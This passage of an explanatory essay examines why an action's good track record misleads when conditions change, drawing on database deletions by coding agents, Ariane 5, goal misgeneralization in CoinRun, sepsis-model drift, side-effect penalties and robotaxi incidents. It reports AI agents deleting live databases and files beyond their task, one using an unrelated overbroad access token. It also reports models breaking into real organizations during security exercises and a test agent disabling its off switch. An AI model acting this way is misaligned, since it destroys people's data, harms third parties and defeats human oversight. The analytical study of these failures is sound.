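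The action was familiar when described as "compare two schemas". Even the fuller description "compare two schemas using a shadow database" would have had a good record, although Prisma clears that database every time it does this with an address the developer has supplied. The only new part was the target of this familiar destructive step. Earlier runs would have counted as harmless because the databases they cleared were disposable.

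The evidence for this incident is thin because the whole story depends on one developer's word. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three sources: the Reddit post and two pages of commentary. Antipov also relays the post.

The mechanism has better support. Prisma's documentation warns that using the main database's address for the shadow database "might delete all the data". A user of the hosting company Railway described the same mistake with the same command (azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*). The command removed every table from a live business's database, which had been healthy, with 66 schema changes applied. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so people may be able to make this mistake without one.

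Prisma had already added a safeguard against agents that erase databases. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, the tool detects several popular coding agents and asks for explicit confirmation before it runs `migrate reset`, which exists to wipe a database. But `migrate diff` can also wipe one, although its name suggests a comparison. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, confirms that the tool emptied the shadow database on every run without a prompt.

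### A deletion meant for the test environment

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The founder published an account of the loss (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

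To do this, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it permitted much more, including deleting volumes. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what produced the request, since a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account is accurate. But the mistake it describes is easy to make. Deleting a test volume is routine, and the request to do it differs from a request to delete a live volume only in the string that identifies the volume.

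The route mattered as well as the target. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Someone who had deleted volumes on the website for years, and had sometimes recovered one, would have learned that deletions can be undone, but this would have been true only of the website. Another customer had already found this out. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that the 48-hour window doesn't cover the programming interface.

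The evidence for this case is much stronger than for the July one, because Railway confirms the request, the source of the token and its excessive powers. The two sides disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the setup process did not make the choice clear. They also wrote at different times. Crane's post describes a company working from a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

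### Software proven on another rocket

The best-documented case is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its flight on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system has to align itself before launch, and on Ariane 4 this took 45 minutes or more. Engineers wanted to be able to restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the whole alignment, so they let the alignment function keep running for a short while. After a normal launch, it was therefore still running about 40 seconds into the flight. The arrangement had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch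 sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software with a good record.

During those 40 seconds, the function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format with a maximum value of 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high in that time. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit. The unit treated this as a fault and shut down. Its backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

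The action was familiar when described as "run the alignment function during the first 40 seconds of flight", but new when described as "run it on Ariane 5's trajectory", which nobody had done even in simulation. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the problem, because the overflow could not happen on that rocket's trajectory. A longer record would only have pushed the upper bound on the overflow rate closer to Ariane 4's true rate of zero.

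The project partners had the missing detail, Ariane 5's trajectory, but jointly agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. Their analysis had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that reasoning. In 1992 the project also dropped a plan to include the real units in full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. Lions accepts that the technical arguments for dropping it were valid but sees a "definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation.

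The board could be confident in these findings because it had flight data, the memory of both recovered units and the source code, and because simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. In its summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepts that the tests were not representative enough.

### Were these access-control failures?

Many people drew a simpler lesson from the database cases. Antipov attributes the July accident as much to the agent's unlimited access as to its error, and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human approval for destructive commands. Techzine lists similar problems at PocketOS: a token with broad powers, no confirmation step and no separation between environments. Madden blames the tools instead of the agents, in a post that also promotes a new version of one of those tools. On any of these views, it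 hardly matters how familiar the action was, because the agent should not have been able to erase a live database.

This is the right advice for preventing such accidents. Read-only access would have stopped the July reset, and a token limited to web domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Both restrictions are easier to verify than an estimated harm rate. Railway now delays every deletion made through its API by 48 hours, which is better still in one respect because nobody has to recognize disastrous deletions in advance.

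But most access rules also rely on descriptions, which can leave out the same details. Prisma's confirmation step applied to a command by name, and another command could do similar damage. Crane thought of the PocketOS token as a token for web domains because that was its purpose, but its access wasn't restricted to that purpose.

A safeguard failed this way in a file deletion reported in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had told Claude Code to carry out eleven repair jobs on copies of some software and leave the live files alone. The last job involved rebuilding an old test copy. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy, and the script followed the junctions. It deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live, in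 103 seconds.

The script checked for links, but press accounts differ on why the check failed. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says it looked for symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer from Windows junctions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the script protected the junctions at one level but missed the folders nested below. On both accounts, the safeguard defined a link to live files too narrowly. The source is again a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The ten earlier jobs had gone well, but even if all eleven had been alike, ten successes would have ruled out only harm rates above 26%.

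OpenAI has acknowledged a similar fault in its own coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to make `$HOME`, which normally means a user's main folder, refer to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real main folder by mistake. An instruction to delete `$HOME` is the same text whichever folder it refers to, so a rule or a count based on the text could not have told the two cases apart. Sottiaux notes that this mostly happened when users had turned off the protections that confine the agent, which is a point in favor of access control.

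The objection fits Ariane 5 less well. The alignment function did not exceed its permissions, and nobody had withheld an approval. The unit shut down because its specification required that after any such fault. Tighter access rules would not have prevented this, but a test using Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the problem.

Access control lets people choose how to describe an action, and they may know which differences matter. A system that only counts trials cannot identify those differences. People can choose better descriptions by using an action's effects and conditions instead of its name. Madden says that the new version of Prisma does some of this. It marks each planned operation as destructive or not, and before changing anything it checks that the database is in the exact state for which the change was planned, so it should refuse to proceed if given the wrong address.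 Madden offers no figures on how well this works, and concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that holds the database's credentials and connects to it directly.

The Ariane board similarly recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. A pessimistic learner could do something similar by storing the range of trial conditions with each count and treating anything outside that range as untried. If someone had thought to record horizontal velocity, the alignment function's good record would have included the highest velocity at which it had run, and Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have been far outside that range.

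## When nothing observable marks the change

The Ariane engineers could have checked horizontal velocity against past flights because the rocket's own equipment measured it. Other changes are harder to catch. When an object moves in a camera image, the system's estimate of its own uncertainty may not change, though a better detector could catch the move. But no detector that relies on the system's observations can catch a change that leaves no trace in them. For example, a cook with a heavy cold can't smell gas filling the kitchen, so the stove seems the same as on any other morning.

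### Estimating uncertainty without counts

The penalty in a lower confidence bound has so far come from a count of trials. Counting works when a system faces a short list of situations, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero. Designers therefore use substitutes that come from trained models:

- A *confidence measure* uses the model's own output. If the model gives each action a probability and even the most probable action scores low, the system treats the situation as uncertain.
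- An *ensemble* is a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are thin, so their disagreement can serve as the penalty.
- A *novelty detector* measures how far a new input lies from the training inputs. One popular version, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map the training inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and treats a new input as novel if it lands far from the center.

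An ensemble can be unanimous and wrong because its members share more than their subject. Write the error of member $i$ as

$$\hat\mu_i - \mu_{\text{now}} = b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the error that all members have in common and $e_i$ is peculiar to one of them. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$. Suppose five models learn the value of the familiar action from the same record and estimate it at 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. Their standard deviation is 0.007. If the true value has since fallen to 0.30, the shared error is 0.50, about 70 times as large, and adding more members would not reveal it. The same thing can happen without any change in the world's rules. If two explanations fit the training data equally well, every member may settle on whichever is easier to learn.

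Novelty detectors and confidence measures have a related weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures what its users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A confidence measure reflects how certain the model is when choosing among the labels it knows. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs. Many novelty detectors measure distance in a model's internal features, which the model learned for a different purpose.

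In one demonstration, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Given a picture of a dog and one from a familiar category, a novelty detector rated the dog as more novel only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. The researchers also trained a classifier on the features of both old and new images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder image collections, even this classifier could not clearly separate old images from new ones, because the network had discarded the information needed to do so.

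They conclude that larger models, more data and ensembles do not remove the basic mismatch, although they accept that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that reduce every input to a single score, and finds that their unavoidable errors occur mostly where new inputs closely resemble old ones. This is a problem for a system that prefers familiar actions, because it will act most readily in situations that closely resemble the old ones.

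### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still skilfully reached the right end but missed the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" had earned the same rewards, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example.

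By the end of training, the agent collected the coin in about 95% of levels by running right. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an agent could at least notice that something had changed and call for help. At any step, it could request an action from a second agent that had trained on levels with moved coins. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking.

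The five confidence measures that Trinh and colleagues tried all did better than never asking for help, but significantly worse than asking at random. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. Most of its requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. The better of two versions of Deep SVDD roughly matched random asking, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin. The claim that standard detectors do no better than chance at noticing a moved goal comes from these results. However, Trinh and colleagues measured how much reward the agent earned by asking for help, not what share of moved coins each method detected.

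To find out whether any method could have done better, the researchers trained two more helpers directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real designer could not do in advance. The helper that received the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the original agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay. The coin was therefore visible in the image but apparently missing from the features the agent had learned.

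Later results are mixed about which method works best, but they do not show that the standard detectors work well. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up that he co-wrote with Czempin and others. The follow-up was still under submission, so this is a co-author's summary. In it, once the agent asks for help, the helper keeps control until the end of the level. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat a baseline that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. A simple confidence measure did beat it, contrary to the 2024 result, and so did a rule that asks with a fixed probability at every step. That rule is essentially the random baseline from 2024, so asking at random moments has done well in both studies.

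Plaut doesn't find this reassuring. The rule works because an agent that has been playing for a while without success probably needs help, and because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm in the meantime. An agent with a destructive mistaken goal might do damage before asking for help.

The weakness appears in more than one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared methods for requesting help in 19 simulated environments, including a version of CoinRun where the levels became harder and the coin stayed in the same place. Simple confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, asking at random did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three. Helpers trained on the test conditions did better in 15 environments when they could see the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal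 features or outputs. All of this evidence comes from games and simulated robots, and Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in large language models.

More varied training is the most successful remedy in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the wrong goal less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a modest amount of variety was enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. (*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning on the new levels, without rewards, also went for the coin.) The standard agent in that paper trained on 100,000 levels with the coin in one place and ignored it when it moved. But designers can supply the right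 variety only if they already suspect that the coin's position matters.

Even an agent that detected every change would not necessarily know which actions had become harmful. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. The robot may well recognize that the vase is new, but its training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. It would still need to learn that from another source.

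### Information the agent cannot yet read

An agent can also have all the relevant information and be unable to interpret it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, call this *implicit partial observability*. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In its training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo with an unfamiliar drawing, it may read the map correctly only, say, 90% of the time, and looking through the windows would then be the better choice.

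The map gives the otters' location in every zoo, but the robot can't be sure how to read the new drawing. Several interpretations are consistent with all the maps it has studied, and each implies a different location. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a game in which an environment is drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, weighted by how plausible each is, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. They call the game an *epistemic POMDP*, after partially observed Markov decision processes, the standard name for decision problems with hidden information. If the initial plausibilities are right, an agent's expected score in this game equals its expected score in the real test.

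The best strategy in new situations can differ sharply from the best strategy in training. In one experiment, an agent had to guess the type of clothing in an image until it got the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Standard training produced an agent that always made the same guess for the same image. That is ideal when the guess is right, but when the agent misread a new image, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Suppose it misreads 10% of new images and has a limit of 20 guesses per image. It would then lose an average of two points per image. If it ruled out each wrong answer instead, it would make at most nine mistakes on a misread image with ten possible labels, and lose at most 0.9 points per image on average.

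The repeated guess resembles a familiar action under changed conditions, since it worked on every training image and the agent has no plan for when it fails. Ghosh and colleagues propose training several policies on different parts of the data and using them together, and report significant gains on several games from the same suite as CoinRun. More training examples would also help, because with enough zoos the robot would learn to read maps properly and the uncertainty would disappear.

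### Hidden causes and the age of the data

More data of the same kind does not remove uncertainty about a hidden cause. Let $z$ stand for a condition that the system never observes, such as whether there is gas in the kitchen. The record of results $r$ after action $a$ in situation $s$ then reflects an average over that condition:

$$P(r \mid s,a) = \sum_z P(z \mid s,a)\, P(r \mid s,a,z)$$

More trials give a more precise average for the past mix of hidden conditions, but they don't show which condition holds today.

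In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish data that cover too little of the environment from an environment that changes after data collection ends. They want systems to keep adapting in both cases, but a system can't adapt to a change until an observation reveals it. Before then, it can at best estimate how likely a change is.

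A simple estimate uses the age of the data. Suppose that each day there is a fixed chance $h$ that conditions change for good. The chance that they have changed by the time the data are $t$ days old is

$$1 - (1-h)^t$$

If conditions have a 0.1% chance of changing each day and the data are a year old, the probability that they have changed is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%, regardless of how many trials were recorded. If the familiar action is worth 0.80 under the old conditions and 0.30 under the new ones, its expected value today is 0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.30, or about 0.65. Someone who can't tell which conditions hold should choose as if the action were worth 0.65, even though its actual value is either 0.80 or 0.30. The lower confidence bound from the old data is still 0.788 because it doesn't account for the chance that conditions have changed.

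| Age of the data | Chance that conditions have changed | Expected value of the familiar action |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 0.79 |
| 90 days | 9% | 0.76 |
| 1 year | 31% | 0.65 |
| 2 years | 52% | 0.54 |
| 3 years | 67% | 0.47 |

After a year, the possibility of change lowers the expected value by about 0.15, compared with a penalty of 0.012 for sampling error.

This discount affects the choice between actions only if it applies to them unequally. Suppose the two actions in the earlier example both have year-old records and would both drop to 0.30 after a change. Discounting their lower bounds gives 0.639 for the familiar action and 0.597 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar action still ranks higher. If the 100 trials of the unfamiliar action took place yesterday, its bound is still about 0.728, and it ranks higher instead. A small recent record can therefore support an action more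 strongly than a large old one, but a system that only counts trials cannot account for this.

The result also depends heavily on the daily chance of change. At 0.01% a day, the chance of a change within a year is under 4%, and the expected value is 0.78. At 1% a day, a change within a year is almost certain, and the expected value is 0.31. A long history can limit how high this rate could be, but the limit depends on how much time the history covers. Ten thousand trials in one afternoon provide almost no evidence about how often conditions change from year to year. Even ten years of observation without a change rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.08% a day, and a rate of 0.08% would mean a 26% chance of a change in any given year.

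Real conditions often change gradually and do less harm than the sudden fall in this example, though the harm can still matter. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained on intensive care patients admitted in 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have among 100 patients from the earlier period.

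### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Conditions changed much more abruptly for another sepsis model. Many US hospitals use software from Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the model was producing spurious alerts because the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A temperature of 39°C looked the same as it had the year before, but it was now a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis.

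Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

A single patient's readings could look ordinary, so a novelty detector that examined patients one at a time might have flagged little. The change was easier to see in the total number of alerts. Michigan paused the system three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, following nurses' reports of too many alerts. The nurses also knew there was a pandemic, information that the model's past data could not have contained.

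It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. That could explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that turned the model off, describe the alerts as spurious. Even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, since hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

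Finlayson and colleagues list less noticeable changes of the same kind. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, a detectable level no longer means what it did before. An update to the records software can unintentionally redefine a variable. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor their models' accuracy and have staff report new equipment, software and practices. A report of a new laboratory test, for example, can alert the hospital before the model makes a mistake.

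### Test targets that were real

An AI system can also be wrong about the setting as a whole. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this led to a real intrusion.

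Breaking into a target is routine in such an exercise, and harmless as long as the target is fake. When the models came across real systems, they mistook them for part of the exercise. At first, they had little evidence to the contrary. Anthropic notes that designers deliberately fill these exercises with realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

Signs that the systems were real appeared later, and the models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the system was real but never stopped because of this, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and that its plan would then be wrong. It dismissed this possibility, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date, which was correct, as proof that the environment was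 staged. A model whose training data end earlier might well find the current year implausible, although Anthropic does not offer this explanation. An internal research model concluded that its target had no connection to the exercise and stopped.

So only the early part of each incident involved a change with no observable sign. After that, the models had evidence to weigh against an explicit statement in their instructions. Mythos 5 noticed unexpected features, as a good novelty detector would, but interpreted them as signs of a simulation.

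Anthropic, which has an interest in how readers see these events, describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it concedes that Mythos 5 behaved less well than it should have. When it published the account, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It also warns against reading much into the differences between the models, since the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It lists checking every route to the internet before the exercises began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. This check would not have depended on the models recognizing where they were.

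## Why doing nothing, stopping or deferring also has consequences

The model that stopped during one of Anthropic's security exercises made the right choice, and stopping had almost no downside because an unfinished exercise harms nobody. Many safety proposals are based on cases like this and have a system stop, wait or ask a human whenever it is unsure.

The *null action* is the option of doing nothing, stopping or leaving things as they are. It is usually the most familiar option, since people leave most things alone most of the time. Its effects still depend on conditions as much as any other action's do. A cook who smells gas and does nothing avoids the explosion that lighting a match would cause, but the kitchen keeps filling with gas until someone closes the valve.

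### Assuming what doing nothing is worth

A cautious designer might let a system act only when it is confident that acting beats doing nothing. Write $v_0$ for the assumed value of the null action and $L(a)$ for the lower confidence bound of the best available action. The system acts if

$$L(a) > v_0$$

and otherwise does nothing. When it acts, the action's true mean is very probably at least $L(a)$, and therefore above $v_0$. When it does nothing, it gets $v_0$. Either way, it very probably does at least as well as it would by doing nothing.

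This guarantee is only useful if $v_0$ is what doing nothing is worth now. Suppose the designers set it at 0.75, and the only alternative is the unfamiliar action from the earlier example, with a true mean of 0.85 and a bound of 0.728. The system does nothing and forgoes 0.10 each time. If conditions then change so that doing nothing is worth only 0.20, the system still compares 0.728 with 0.75 and still does nothing, but now it forgoes 0.65 each time. The guarantee technically holds, because the system does as well as it would by doing nothing, but that is now worth only 0.20.

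The guarantee fails if the system underestimates the value of doing nothing. Suppose the familiar action is also available, and doing nothing has become worth 0.95 (perhaps because most patients now recover without treatment), but the system still values it at 0.75. The familiar action's bound of 0.788 is above 0.75, so the system takes that action and gets 0.80 instead of the 0.95 it would have got by doing nothing.

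Estimating the value of doing nothing from past data can mislead, because people don't choose at random when to do nothing. Suppose a factory's operators have handled 10,000 alarms. They judged 9,900 minor and left them alone, and 99% of those turned out fine. They intervened in the 100 serious ones, and 80 of those turned out fine. The lower confidence bound on the rate of good outcomes is 0.978 for doing nothing and 0.678 for intervening. A system that compares these bounds without accounting for severity would therefore ignore the next serious alarm, even though the operators intervened in every serious one.

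If the system counts alarms separately by severity, it has no record of a serious alarm being ignored. It then has no evidence that doing nothing is safe, so someone has to work out what would happen if nobody intervened.

### Inaction as a baseline

Some methods for limiting side effects also depend on a judgment about what doing nothing would lead to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a family of penalties in which an agent receives, at each step,

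$$r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a *baseline* state to compare with the actual state $s$, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has to cross a room will walk around a vase, because the few seconds saved by going through the vase are worth less than the penalty. It will still break eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large.

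Their measure of distance is *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. Suppose a room holds two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four possible states. If we ignore the time the agent's moves take, the agent can reach all four states at the start. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

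Turner and colleagues built on this idea in 2019 with *attainable utility*. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, who compare the two measures in a later version of their paper, it is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is a set of arbitrary goals, and $V_r(s)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $r$ from state $s$. This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses.

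Both measures need a baseline. The simplest is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the designers switched the agent on. This works well if nothing else changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent had nothing to gain from touching the dish. But eating sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline and either measure took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

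The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

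The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has nothing to offset. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates the agent staying idle from both the actual state and the baseline state. Putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing at first, but a few steps later the vase is broken in one simulation and intact in the other. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad behavior in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third where the agent could get a box permanently stuck in a corner.

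| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Penalty if the agent never acts | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at switch-on | Can be large if the world changes by itself | The agent takes away the sushi |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | None | The agent puts the vase back to be smashed |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | None | The agent may ignore damage that inaction would also cause |

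An example from Krakovna and colleagues illustrates the last problem in the table. An agent is driving a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment means a crash. It spills coffee in the car. The penalty depends on how the outcome of spilling the coffee and then letting go of the wheel differs from the outcome of letting go immediately. In both cases the car crashes and the coffee ends up on the floor, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

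In a predictable world, as in these three tests, an agent that never acts receives no penalty under either inaction baseline, whatever happens around it. The sushi test shows why designers want this. But the vase was also on a belt, and the agent saved it only because that was its task. If its task had been to sweep the floor, this kind of penalty would have given it no reason to reach for the vase. The penalty limits what the agent itself changes, but people also care about harm the agent allows.

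The agents in these experiments also had a perfect simulator that showed what would happen if they did nothing. Outside a small simulated world, an agent would have to predict this, and if conditions had changed, its prediction could be as outdated as any other estimate.

A low-impact agent also may not accept being stopped. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, versions of the penalty that counted only losses of ability let the agent disable the switch, presumably because staying on is not a loss. Versions that counted gains as well as losses prevented this, but they can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

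### A car that pulled over

Driverless cars have a kind of null action built in, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that the car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

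According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software often pulled the car out of traffic after a collision and sometimes kept it where it was, depending on the place of impact, the apparent severity and who else was involved. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise later published the findings of an outside engineering firm, which listed an error in the car's map as a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this.

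Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove a million miles would have only a 1% to 10% chance of encountering one. Pulling over could therefore have worked well for millions of miles before anyone discovered the problem.

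In this case, doing less would have been better. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, noted in its acknowledgment of the recall that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still that night. But a rule to "stop safely when in doubt" would not have been enough, because both responses were ways of stopping safely, and the software had to know what had happened to choose between them.

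Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote worker's approval to move, because it had recent evidence that it had probably hit a pedestrian. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and saw what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

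### Cars that waited for permission

During the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars caused trouble by standing still when they were in the way. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

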